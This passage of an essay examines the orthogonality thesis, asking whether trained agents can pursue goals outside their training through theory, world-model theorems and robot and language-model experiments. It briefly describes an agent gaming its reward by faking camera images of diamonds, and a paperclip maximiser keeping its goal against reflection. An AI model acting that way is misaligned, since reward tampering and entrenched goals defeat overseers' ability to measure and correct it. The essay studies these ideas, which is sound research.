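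This failure comes from one way of training. Engineers could first teach the agent to read and to turn dials, and it would then open the safe almost immediately. Goals that take longer than any training run, such as keeping a forest healthy for three hundred years, are a harder problem. No agent could practise such a goal from beginning to end, although it might practise on simulated forests or learn the necessary skills from shorter tasks. A sceptic could still doubt that these substitutes would be enough, but that doubt concerns particular methods, and Armstrong's claim covers all of them.

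Goals whose success nobody can measure are a more serious problem. Suppose engineers want an agent to make diamonds and reward it whenever a camera shows diamonds. An agent that puts convincing pictures of diamonds in front of the camera earns the same reward as one that makes diamonds. If the pictures are easier to make, training will favour the agent that makes pictures. The engineers can add a scale and a hardness test, but these only give the agent more readings to fake.

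It is hard to produce an agent that wants diamonds by rewarding it for what sensors detect, but this need not make diamonds harder to pursue than pictures of diamonds. An agent that already wanted diamonds would predict that tampering with the camera creates none, so it would look for carbon instead.

In a footnote, Armstrong sets aside the difficulties of measuring goals, so his argument does not address this problem. Yudkowsky describes a version of it on Arbital and attributes it to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, though he warns that the attribution may not be exact. Christiano suggests that perhaps only some tractable goals can remain stable in a powerful agent with limited computing resources. One possible reason is that when such an agent retrains parts of itself, it can adequately supervise only goals defined directly on sense data. Christiano does not think this is the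 most likely outcome but gives it significant probability. Yudkowsky says it would be bad news because the excluded goals might include the ones friendly to humans.

If Christiano's worry is correct, the weak form could still be true, since an agent that wants diamonds might be possible even if nobody could train one. Yudkowsky treats the practical question separately, under the name value loadability. He defines this as the claim that at least one development method that humans could feasibly use leaves them free to choose an advanced agent's goal. It resembles the retraining claim but adds the condition that people can carry out the method. It would be false if every feasible method could instil only goals about sense data.

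Armstrong, too, is less confident about agents that people could build. He argues strongly against the idea that all human-designed superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals. He considers it more plausible that designers would be unable to give them some types of goal, and he accepts that if this were true of large categories of goals, it would contradict the thesis as it applies to designed superintelligences.

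The strong form, which allows no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal, is also at risk, though not from a failed goal swap. A failed swap shows only that one network learned skills for other goals. A new agent trained for G might still be as capable as any other.

Difficulty in training can matter to the thesis even though the finished agent might work perfectly well, because a highly intelligent agent will probably go on learning and may design successors. It then faces the engineers' problem of instilling the goal. Yudkowsky says that the thesis, as he intends it, would be wrong if some goals made it especially difficult for an agent to ensure that it keeps pursuing them, or to work out what kind of successor would want them. A diamond maker that retrained itself using sensor readings would have to guard against coming to make pictures of diamonds instead. An agent that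 only ever wanted a certain camera image would not have this problem. The diamond maker would therefore be at a disadvantage because of its goal, even if both goals were equally easy to plan for.

In the comments under the Arbital article, Yudkowsky proposed a standard for how large a disadvantage would refute the strong form. He would count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about equal to it in technology. A commenter called Paul, presumably Christiano, had assumed a stricter standard, on which the paperclip maximiser's efficiency must approach 100% as agents become more sophisticated. Paul also suggested that redirecting an agent from sense data to other ends might always take a constant fraction of its resources. If that fraction were 3%, the agent would meet Yudkowsky's standard but never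 the stricter one, and if it were 10%, the agent would meet neither.

Nobody has measured this difficulty, and the goal-swapping experiments help little. In the simulated tests, the experimenters' software tracked the exact position of the block or walker, so measuring success was easy. The agents' failures on new goals must have had other causes, and those causes are not clearly connected to the extra difficulty that would refute the strong form.

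### Counting narrow agents as less intelligent

Another defence is that agents with limited goal ranges are not intelligent enough to test the thesis. It relies on a well-known definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, quoted by Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Suppose an examiner scores agents by their average success over many tasks, one in ten of which has a goal from the training range. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on practised goals and 20% on the rest scores

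0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 20% = 27.5%.

By this measure the agent was never very intelligent, so its failures on new goals don't count against a thesis about highly intelligent agents.

Counting every failure on a new goal as lower intelligence risks making the thesis true by definition. No agent could then be both highly intelligent and badly limited in its goals, whatever experimenters found. In the extreme case, "highly intelligent" would mean able to pursue any tractable goal well when given it, so every highly intelligent agent would be switchable by definition. Evidence could then settle only whether such an agent is possible, and agents that fail on most goals cannot show that it is.

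The definition also restricts the evidence a defender can use. If a grid walker is too limited for its failures at switching goals to count against the thesis, its successes cannot count in favour either, and it no longer illustrates how intelligence and goals can vary independently. The same is true of the household robot policies that follow instructions in ordinary language.

Bostrom's definition doesn't require a highly intelligent agent to succeed at many final goals. A less circular reason to expect breadth from such an agent is that an ambitious final goal usually requires many subgoals. An agent that wanted to count the sand on Boracay would have to travel there, obtain equipment, deal with people who objected to the digging, and repair whatever broke. A policy that was competent only at goals it had practised would soon meet a subgoal it could not handle. An agent capable of counting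 the sand would therefore need wide competence even if its final goal never changed, whether or not intelligence is defined to include such competence.

### Whether a broad intelligence would keep its goal

The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that breadth creates its own difficulty. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. They criticize the argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity because they think one of its premises requires general intelligence and the other requires instrumental intelligence.

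Müller and Cannon use game-playing programs to explain the difference. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is superhuman at those games but threatens no one. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's psychology. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a system that could consider such things would not also question its own final goal. Humans do question their goals and sometimes revise them. Müller and Cannon conclude that the thesis needs substantial new arguments if it is to apply to general intelligence.

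Dismissing narrow agents as unintelligent excludes the agents that fail on new goals, but those that remain are closer to the kind for which Müller and Cannon doubt the orthogonality thesis.

The mathematician Olle Häggström answers Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that all intelligence can be seen as instrumental, because it is hard to name any part of it that would not serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, since by definition it would surpass humans in virtually every domain, including ethical reasoning, but he disputes that reflection would usually change the goal.

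Suppose an AI that wants paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better aim. It hasn't yet changed its goal, so it compares the two aims by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching to ecosystems would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the paperclip maker unless it adopted the ecosystem goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agreed. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips than refusing.

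Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go player. They object that believers in the thesis assume it can think that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström replies that it could consider both. If "utility" means games of Go won, the second thought is false, all else being equal, and a very intelligent agent would reject it just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. It could also work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and still have no reason to care.

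This is a good answer to the charge that the line between the two kinds of thought is arbitrary, but it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, as Häggström himself points out. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip maker could not recognise that ecosystems matter more, Häggström replied that an AI which switched for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this reply is partly circular because it makes the same assumption. The assumption might be false if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn and that motivate whoever learns them. Häggström is sceptical of that combination but does not rule it out. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, he also describes a middle position, on which superintelligent agents would settle on goals from a limited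 set, with more than one member but far fewer than the thesis allows.

Neither side of this exchange discusses how an agent acquires its skills. In Häggström's story about the threat, the paperclip maker rewrites its goal and joins in preserving ecosystems, and Häggström assumes it would be good at its new work. That is fair for a superintelligence, which by definition is skilled in nearly every domain. But a trained agent that had practised only making paperclips might sincerely adopt the new goal and then fail at it, as Jung and colleagues' robot fumbled a familiar mug when only the position of the plate had changed.

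## The view that narrow goal ranges come from narrow training

On this view, most trained agents have limited goal ranges because people have so far trained them on narrow sets of goals. A robot that has only carried things to the left side of a table has had no reason to learn how to reach the right side, so its failure there may reveal more about its training than about trained agents in general. Agents with wider training could pursue many goals that nobody had trained them for. A broad enough agent might keep its competence when someone replaces its goal, as the constructive argument assumes.

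### Subgoals as practice for other goals

An agent with only one final goal still practises pursuing many goals. Each subgoal of Bostrom's sand counter, such as obtaining equipment, could be another agent's final goal. If the sand counter's owner gave it the goal of delivering equipment to Boracay instead, it would already have most of the necessary skills.

Armstrong uses subgoals to widen the range of final goals that an AI could have. He observes that people's subgoals seem to vary far more than their final goals: people solve equations, walk dogs, assemble cars and put sharks into tanks, usually for the sake of something else. In his example, a person forced at gunpoint to pursue a goal keeps the same abilities. An AI could likewise combine a humanlike system with a very simple part that plays the gunman, which only has to measure progress towards its goal and punish the rest of the system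 when there is none. The two parts could equally be an employer and an employee, with an internal reward signal as wages. Armstrong expects that a humanlike employee or victim would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors, and the system would then no longer need the gunman.

Armstrong has a stranger proposal for superintelligent AI. A superintelligence that cared about humans might work towards almost any goal for one day if it expected a large enough reward afterwards. Its operators could switch it off at the end of the day, before giving the reward, and make the same offer to a fresh copy the next morning. Armstrong admits that such tricks may or may not work. If they did, the system would use its skill to pursue goals it did not share.

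A threat or a wage can redirect only the skills that a person already has or could acquire in the time available. Someone who has never played the violin cannot perform a concerto, even at gunpoint. The subgoal argument therefore works well for an agent with a very wide range of subgoals and badly for a robot arm that has only moved blocks.

It also works better for some new goals than for others. Most ambitious projects require money, transport and cooperation, so an agent can carry its skill at obtaining these from one project to the next. But if the sand counter's owner asked it to write a great tragedy instead, its skill at buying supplies would help little with the writing.

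A more awkward problem is that an agent may fail at a subgoal it has practised many times when the final goal changes, as Jung and colleagues' robot did with its mug. A human employee can usually still lift a cup when asked to deliver it somewhere else. The subgoal argument must also assume that an agent stores what it learns in a form it can use for other goals. A world model would be such a form, because an action's effects do not depend on why the agent took it.

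### What broad competence requires an agent to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that is good enough at a varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The result applies however the agent was trained, and whether or not it was built with an explicit planner.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and always has at least two actions to choose from. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The agent sees the full state of the environment. It is a goal-conditioned policy that can use the whole history so far and always returns one definite action.

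The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, on the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues build composite goals from these by putting them in sequence and offering alternatives. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a composite goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

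Some goals depend on luck, so the theorem compares the agent with the best possible one rather than requiring it to succeed at every goal. An agent has failure rate δ if its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, for every composite goal of depth n or less. If the best possible maintenance robot would succeed half the time, a robot with δ = 0.04 must succeed at least 48% of the time.

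The proof is a procedure for finding out what the agent knows by watching what it chooses. Suppose that pressing a worn switch lights a lamp 30% of the time. An experimenter can give the agent this either-or goal:

- move left first, then press the switch 100 times and have the lamp light at most k times; or
- move right first, then press the switch 100 times and have the lamp light more than k times.

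The agent cannot influence how often the lamp lights, so it can only pick the likelier alternative, and its first move reveals its choice. The best possible agent moves right when k is 10 and left when k is 50. As the experimenter raises k one step at a time, the agent switches from right to left at k = 30, the smallest number for which "at most k" is the better bet. Dividing 30 by 100 gives the probability, 0.3. The experimenter can repeat this for every combination of state, action and outcome to recover a complete world model from the agent's behaviour alone.

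An imperfect agent gives a blurred answer. With δ = 0.04, it can choose the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least 96% as likely as the other, so it can go wrong only near the switching point. Each try also adds two subgoals, one for returning to the right state and acting and one for the outcome, so 100 tries require a goal of depth 201. Richens and colleagues show that the error in the recovered probability is at most

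√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent with δ = 0.04 and an event with P = 0.5, the bound is about 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. Even a poor agent must know a lot if it can handle long enough goals. An agent with δ = 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but the bound still falls to 0.05 at depth 2,001.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. For P = 0.01 at depth 51, it is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so estimates of zero and 0.03 would both be within the permitted error. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent may not need to learn some unlikely transitions. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of P would require a depth of about 20,600. An agent could therefore do well at its everyday goals but badly at a new goal that depends on the exact odds of a rare event, such as pricing flood insurance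 fairly.

The proof doesn't require competence at every goal of depth n, which is its most useful feature for the contingent view. The experimenter asks only about a small collection of either-or goals. Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent could not perform well on certain sets of simple tasks without learning enough about the world to generalise, in principle, to any task. If an agent must learn facts about its surroundings to do well at varied training goals, those facts are also available for goals it has never practised.

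They also find that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. In their example, an environment has two features, and one influences the other. To pursue goals there, an agent needs to know how the pair will change after each action. It doesn't need to know which feature influences the other, although it might if somebody altered the environment. Many of the robot tests changed the situation along with the goal, so some of the failures may come from the new situation rather than the new goal.

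### Recovering a model from agents that often fail

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The researchers trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, and then gave them either-or goals of depths from 10 to 600.

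The agents did not meet the theorem's assumptions. At every depth and every level of experience, they failed completely on some goals, and a single complete failure is enough to make the theorem's guarantee empty. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the probabilities was 0.066 using goals of depth 10 and about 0.031 using goals of depth 200 or more. An error of 0.03 is small because each action has at most five possible outcomes, so their average probability is at least 0.2. Deeper goals did not help much when the agent had little knowledge. For agents with only 500 steps, the error never fell below 0.155.

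This result helps the contingent view because it shows that an agent can fail completely on particular goals while knowing its environment well overall. When a trained agent fails on a new goal, we therefore cannot infer that it lacks the relevant facts.

The result is much weaker evidence that practising goals produces this knowledge. The researchers gave these agents an explicit world model and a planner, and the agents filled in the model from random movement without practising any goals. The extraction procedure succeeded without access to that internal model, so the experiment was a fair test of the method. A test of the contingent view would have to start with an ordinary learned policy, train it on more and more goals, and check whether a world model appeared.

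### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an agent already competent at many goals has a world model. The contingent view also needs the reverse inference, from a world model to competence at new goals. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. An agent might contain everything it needs for a new goal and still act on an old habit. An engineer could extract the model and give it to a separate planner, but the planner would then supply much of the competence.

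The theorem also guarantees only local knowledge. To find out what happens when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state, the experimenter has to ask about goals that involve both. If the grid walker has practised goals in only three of the four rooms, its competence there does not guarantee that it has a model of the fourth, because every question about the fourth room would involve goals outside its training range. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor explains the better-than-chance performance of Schaul and colleagues' network in that room.

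Agents with very short horizons may have no world model. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider agents that care only about the next step, and show that even a perfect one need not know any of the probabilities. For example, if every button on a machine gives the same odds of a prize, an agent that wants a prize on its next press can choose any button and be optimal, whether the odds are one in two or one in a million. Neither theorem covers the grid walker. It plans more than one step ahead, so the second doesn't apply, but each of its goals is a single square, which has depth 1, and the first theorem's error bound divides by zero at n = 1.

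Most goals in the robot experiments also have little depth by this definition, and a robot with a camera rarely sees the full state of its surroundings. Theorems of this type also idealise how the agent receives its task. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that they assume the agent is told which task or domain it faces, so a researcher can recover the world model by varying this input. The paper drops this assumption and studies agents that observe only their own history, so whatever they know about their world has to be in their memory.

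Finally, Richens and colleagues infer from the theorem that training an agent to generalise across a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. Where no agent can learn such a model, success at long goals is not guaranteed. More varied training would not help an agent plan around events that cannot be predicted. This limit applies to every goal that depends on such events, so it is not an objection to orthogonality.

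### The 2026 extension

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions and shortens the list of goals an agent must be good at.

The original proof applies only to agents that always choose the same action in the same circumstances. Cifuentes extends it to agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the two alternatives would choose the better one half the time, and so would meet the standard for δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about the lamp. Below that limit, randomness makes the recovered model less accurate but does not make recovery impossible.

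Cifuentes also extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the either-or goals require almost no skill at getting around. With no time limit, the agent can wander at random until it finds the switch, and it only has to get the first choice between the alternatives right. It might even achieve a goal without noticing. However, the goals must refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent for which everything looked the same could be perfect without knowing anything about the world. Robots that receive their goals as camera images are closer to this case, so the extension may not cover them.

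The third change matters most for the debate about narrow training. "At most 30 lights in 100 presses" is an enormous list of alternatives, one for each order in which the lights could come. Cifuentes needs only two alternatives at a time. The experimenter can ask the agent to choose between the lamp lighting on the next press and staying dark for the next m presses. For a lamp that lights 30% of the time, the probability of three dark presses in a row is 34%, and of four, 24%. A perfect agent therefore bets on darkness when m is 3 and on light when m is 4, and these two choices place the lamp's probability of lighting between about 28% and 32%. Longer runs narrow that range further.

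With these simpler goals, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, rather than 1/√n as in the original bound. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.0009 instead of 0.01 at depth 10,000. The agent also needs to be competent at a vastly smaller set of goals. A fairly modest set of goals could therefore force an agent to learn a detailed model, but the set would still have to include goals about every part of the environment that the model was to cover.

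### Experiments that widen the training goals

Experiments can test whether broader training leads to success on new goals. DeepMind's XLand (2021) and Adaptive Agent (2023) were early large-scale attempts, using agents trained on huge numbers of generated games in a simulated 3D world. More recent work has varied breadth in several ways. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes task scaling, which adds goals within a world whose rules stay fixed, from adding new worlds. Developers can scale tasks by combining old goals, evolving new ones from a few examples, or letting the agent propose its own. According to the paper, task scaling improves generalisation within the world where the agent trained.

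In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran one of the clearest comparisons, although their agents are language models solving puzzles. They wrote 400 programs, each of which generates endless problems of one kind and checks the answers. The tasks include sorting numbers, completing Sudoku grids and finding a path that visits every point of a network once. They set aside 50 kinds at random for testing, then trained each of four language models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the remaining kinds in separate runs, under otherwise identical conditions. All four models became more accurate on the 50 unfamiliar kinds with each increase in the number of training kinds.

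The variety of problems explains this result, not the amount of practice, because even a single program can generate as many problems as anyone wants. In another test, Zeng and colleagues took a small model that had stopped improving on a collection of about 136,000 problems. Further training on all 400 kinds raised its average score on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing with the old collection raised it by only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing. This test doesn't isolate the effect of variety as well, because the new programs also made their problems harder as the model improved, which the researchers found helps by itself.

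It is less clear what the puzzles show about goals. Each new kind of problem specifies a new outcome in words, so a language model can at least express that outcome. But the models had already been trained on a great deal of text before this training, and every puzzle has the same overall form: read a problem, reason about it, and write an answer that a program can check. A model that learned to work more carefully would improve on all of them.

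A smaller experiment comes closer to showing a limit disappear. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to work out a linear rule from a few examples. Each rule corresponds to a point on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. The researchers drew the training rules from one part of the surface and tested the networks on all of it. When that part was small, the networks did well only on rules from inside it. Once that part was large enough, they could handle rules from anywhere on the sphere, including regions left out of training.

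Given only a few examples of a familiar task, the specialists beat the optimal general-purpose method, presumably because they could rule out most of the sphere in advance. A developer who tested only on familiar tasks would therefore have had a reason to prefer narrow training. The researchers saw similar transitions with nonlinear rules. These networks take no actions and pursue no goals in an environment, so the experiment is an analogy for the contingent view and not a direct test of it.

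Results from robots are less encouraging. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on 15, 30 or 45 tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each, and tested them on five new ones. They specified each goal with a video of a person performing the task or, for policies that take language instructions, a detailed written description. In simulation, the best of 15 policies succeeded on 13% of attempts at the new tasks. The policy that did best on its training tasks succeeded on 81% of attempts at those, but only 2% at the new ones. The researchers chose simpler tasks for the new set, so difficulty cannot explain the drop. However, the objects and layouts were also new, so the experiment changed the situation as well as the goal.

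Breadth had a much clearer effect once Zhou and colleagues let each policy practice on ten demonstrations of every new task. One large policy, GR00T-N1.6, then succeeded 67% of the time if it had trained on the other tasks first, and 21% if it had not. Earlier training helped 12 of the 15 policies, and 14 of the 15 had a higher success rate after practice with 45 earlier tasks than with 15. The results on real robots were somewhat better. People who watched the recordings judged that the best policy, XSkill, succeeded in 29% of its attempts at new tasks without any practice, about the same as a copy trained only on the ten demonstrations. Policies that learned from videos also gained some ability to perform new tasks without practice as the number of training tasks rose, but the language-conditioned policy π0.5 did not.

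The number of tasks is evidently a poor measure of breadth. The two robot policies in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* did far better on new tasks after training on the same number of tasks, perhaps because all their tasks came from one benchmark. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work with text, reports that each doubling of the number of training environments improves performance by about the same amount, but that the gains soon level off if the environments are too similar.

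Researchers can also widen an agent's goals without collecting new experience. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* introduces TD-Aug, which uses a learned model to generate outcomes that the agent could reach by combining parts of different recorded journeys. Training on these imagined outcomes as goals significantly improved the agent's performance on unseen pairings of start and goal. Since the recorded journeys were the same, at least some of the original limit must have come from the choice of training goals. But every imagined outcome combines things already in the recordings, so the method fills gaps in the agent's range more than it extends that range.

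Broader training can also make each goal harder to learn. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) varied the number of goals in a version of Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. A standard method, PPO, did worse on average as the set of goals grew, because it used each step of experience to learn about only one goal. A new method, LEO, learns about all the goals from every step, and its performance held steady beyond about 150 goals. A larger set helped with a few goals, such as making a stone pickaxe, apparently because easier goals led the agent to explore places it would otherwise have missed. The tests used goals from the training set, so they don't show how broader training affects performance on new goals. They do suggest that some of the added difficulty comes from inefficient training methods.

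### Whether breadth moves the limit or removes it

A sceptic can accept these improvements and still deny that the limit is contingent. Training on more goals might only enlarge the region in which an agent is competent, with performance falling just as sharply at the new edge. Zhou and colleagues' results are easy to read this way, because tripling the number of tasks made new tasks quicker to learn, but the simulated policies still failed almost completely at them before any practice.

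If engineers can extend an agent's range of goals as far as they like in any direction, they can produce an agent for any goal they choose, which supports the retraining claim. But the constructive argument for the orthogonality thesis concerns a finished agent, so it fails for any goal outside that agent's current range.

Rising scores on a fixed set of new goals, like those that Zeng and colleagues report, cannot settle the matter. For example, three copies of a grid walker might all cross every room in a long corridor during training, but practise stopping only in the first 3, 30 and 300 rooms respectively, with the same total amount of practice. If the experimenter then tests all three on stopping in room 310, the third copy will probably do best on either hypothesis, because room 310 is only just outside the range it practised.

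The experimenter should instead measure how success falls with distance from the edge of each copy's own range. If every copy succeeds 60% of the time one room beyond its range and 5% of the time ten rooms beyond, broader training has only moved the limit. If the third copy does nearly as well a hundred rooms beyond its range as inside it, while the first fails after two, broader training has removed the limit, at least for goals of this kind. The transformers that learned to handle the whole sphere showed roughly this second pattern. The result could also be intermediate, with the distance beyond its range at which a copy still succeeds growing in proportion to the range.

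Distance is harder to define when the new goal is of a different kind, such as visiting every room exactly once. An experimenter could leave whole kinds of goal out of training, vary how many other kinds the agent practises, and measure how much practice it then needs to master a missing kind. If breadth removes the limit, this amount should fall towards zero as the number of practised kinds grows. If the amount levels off at, say, ten demonstrations, some of the agent's competence at each kind of goal can come only from practising that kind.

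## The view that learned competence is tied to its training goals

If agents always needed some practice on a new goal, one explanation would be that their skill consists partly of solutions to the particular goals they have already practised. An agent that learned to put a mug on a plate would then have an ability that nobody could fully redirect to other goals. The constructive argument requires replacing one goal with another, and this would fail for most of the agents that people train.

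Critics who link competence to goals make claims that vary widely in strength. Some apply only to certain architectures. Others imply that separating goals from skills is a disadvantage in every architecture, and a few imply that no highly intelligent agent could have certain goals. Only the last kind of claim, if true, would contradict the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. A disadvantage would threaten the strong form only if it were greater for some goals than for others that are equally hard to achieve.

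### Stored answers

Millidge begins *Orthogonality is expensive* with the point that an agent needs a great deal of computation to plan afresh before every action. Developers therefore usually train a policy that has learned the results of past computation and can respond almost at once. This kind of skill is called amortised because the large amount of computation done in training is spread over many later uses.

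In an earlier essay, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge contrasts this with direct optimisation, in which an agent works out each response when it is needed. A chess program that searches through possible moves needs only the rules and enough computing power, while a purely amortised one would have to learn from millions of games. With unlimited computing power, the searching program would find the best move, but the amortised program would reach only the best guess its training examples support. Extra computation therefore cannot make up for goals that the examples left out.

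An agent that can pursue many goals needs more storage or more computing time than an agent with one fixed goal. On a grid of 100 squares, for example, a policy for one goal can be a table of 100 entries that gives the best move from each square. If the goal changes, many entries become wrong, and the table contains nothing that would help correct them. A table covering every possible goal square needs 10,000 entries. A map listing each square's four neighbours needs only 400 entries and works for every goal, but the agent must search it before moving.

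Neural networks compress such tables, which is why Schaul and colleagues' network had some success with goals it was never trained on. But the compression relies on regularities among the training goals, and a new goal may not share them.

This argument is convincing for amortised architectures, where it ties competence to training goals, and it explains many of the failures in the robot experiments. It applies much less to agents that also plan. Millidge expects advanced AI to be mostly amortised with some direct optimisation added. He thinks humans work this way too, acting automatically in familiar situations and planning when a problem is new and important enough. He counts step-by-step reasoning by language models as a basic form of planning. He also thinks a network trained only to give quick answers might learn to search internally, although he considered this difficult for the architectures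 of the time.

### Information that training discards

Missing information, like stored answers, can be an obstacle to a new goal. Millidge points out that an agent trained by reward alone to turn sensor input into actions learns only what helps it earn that reward. It may never learn information that would matter for a different reward.

Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. Food is behind one of them, with each door equally likely, and a coloured light shows which one, red for left and green for right. During training, the robot's only task is to ring a bell beside the doors. It can do this perfectly with an internal code that is the same under both lights. An engineer then freezes the code and asks the robot to open the door with the food on its first try.

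If Z is the internal code, the robot's best possible chance of success is the average value of

max( P(left | Z), P(right | Z) ).

Since Z is the same under both colours, each probability stays at one half and the robot can do no better than 50%. Even an excellent planner after the code would not help, because it would receive no information about the light. A code that registered the correct colour 90% of the time would allow 90% success. If the robot could try again after opening the wrong door, it would always find the food, but it would open 1.5 doors on average instead of one.

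Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, state the general condition. A code can represent the best policy for a set of rewards if any two situations with the same code require the same behaviour under every reward in the set. The robot's code meets this condition for the bell but not for the food. Adding a reward to the set can only make the condition stricter. In one of the paper's examples, a code merges two states that require different actions, and planning with it achieves half the best possible return.

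Training on objectives other than reward can also discard information. Rakelly and colleagues show that a code trained to identify which action the agent took can lose features outside the agent's control, such as the coloured light here. Training the code to predict the immediate reward as well does not always prevent this. But they prove that a code trained to predict as much as possible about what follows from each action is sufficient for every reward that depends on the state.

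Their proof assumes ideal learning and data that covers every state. A robot that had opened the doors during training, and had learned to predict what was behind them, would need to keep track of the light whatever its reward. The two-door failure therefore shows that competence is tied to training goals only under some training methods. However, an agent that learns to predict may store a great deal that its task never requires.

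The failure also depends on the engineer freezing the code. The light still reaches the robot's camera, so further training could teach the robot to use it. Reward training doesn't penalise a network for discarding information about the light, but it doesn't force the network to discard it either, so a network with spare capacity might keep the information by accident.

### Models that are right enough for one goal

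An agent's explicit world model will not necessarily be useful for other goals. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity should not try to model everything. Its model only has to be right about the policies and value functions that it will use in planning.

To make this exact, let v be a function that gives each state a value. For a policy π, a planner can update the value of state s to

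E[ r + γ v(s′) ],

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on future value. The expectation depends on the model, since the model supplies the probabilities of the possible next states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates, in every state, for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a gust of wind carries a robot to square A, B or C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If A and B are each worth 1 and C is worth 0, the expected value is 0.5. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 also gives 0.5, so its errors about A and B don't affect the result. Now add a second value function, under which A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 0. The true expected value is 0.2, but the mistaken model predicts 0.5. Only the true model is right about both functions, because together they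 require a probability of 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, which leaves 0.5 for C.

Grimm and colleagues calculate how quickly the choice of models narrows. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a modeller must choose 360 numbers to specify the probabilities. If the model must be right about five value functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, for policies that between them cover every action, at most 200 of the numbers remain free. With ten such functions, none remain free, so the model must be exactly right. A value function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones adds no constraint.

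This result supports the view that competence is tied to training goals, because an agent with one goal can plan perfectly with a model that is badly wrong for other goals. It also supports the opposing view, because different goals usually produce different value functions. An agent that plans for enough goals therefore has few acceptable models, and in the limit only the true one. The world-model theorem leads to a similar conclusion from an agent's behaviour. The point about weighted sums suggests why many similar training goals may teach an agent less than a few different ones.

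Trying many ways to pursue a single goal is not a full substitute for practising several goals. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) keeps the reward fixed and requires a model to predict the long-run value of each policy correctly. Even if the model must do this for every possible policy, more than one model will generally pass, and planning with any of them yields the best policy for that reward. If some feature of the world makes no difference to the value of any policy under consideration, a model can be wrong about that feature in any way and still pass. The light is such a feature for bell-ringing policies that ignore it. If the agent also had to find food, a mistake about the light would make it perform worse.

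A separate planner therefore does not make an agent's goal replaceable. The 2021 paper connects value equivalence with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans its moves in games using a learned model. Under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces errors in predicted value, but this need not give it an accurate model of the whole game. Such a system could fail when given a new reward because its model may lack the information that reward depends on, just as a route planner without gradient data cannot find the flattest route.

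There is also some evidence that specialisation saves resources. Grimm and colleagues (2020) compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict every transition as accurately as possible, using small problems such as a four-room grid. The specialised models led to better performance, and their advantage was greatest when the models had little capacity. This supports the view that general models put agents with limited capacity at a disadvantage. It also suggests that the disadvantage could shrink as models grow, although these problems were far too small to show how it would change at high intelligence.

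### The price of serving every goal

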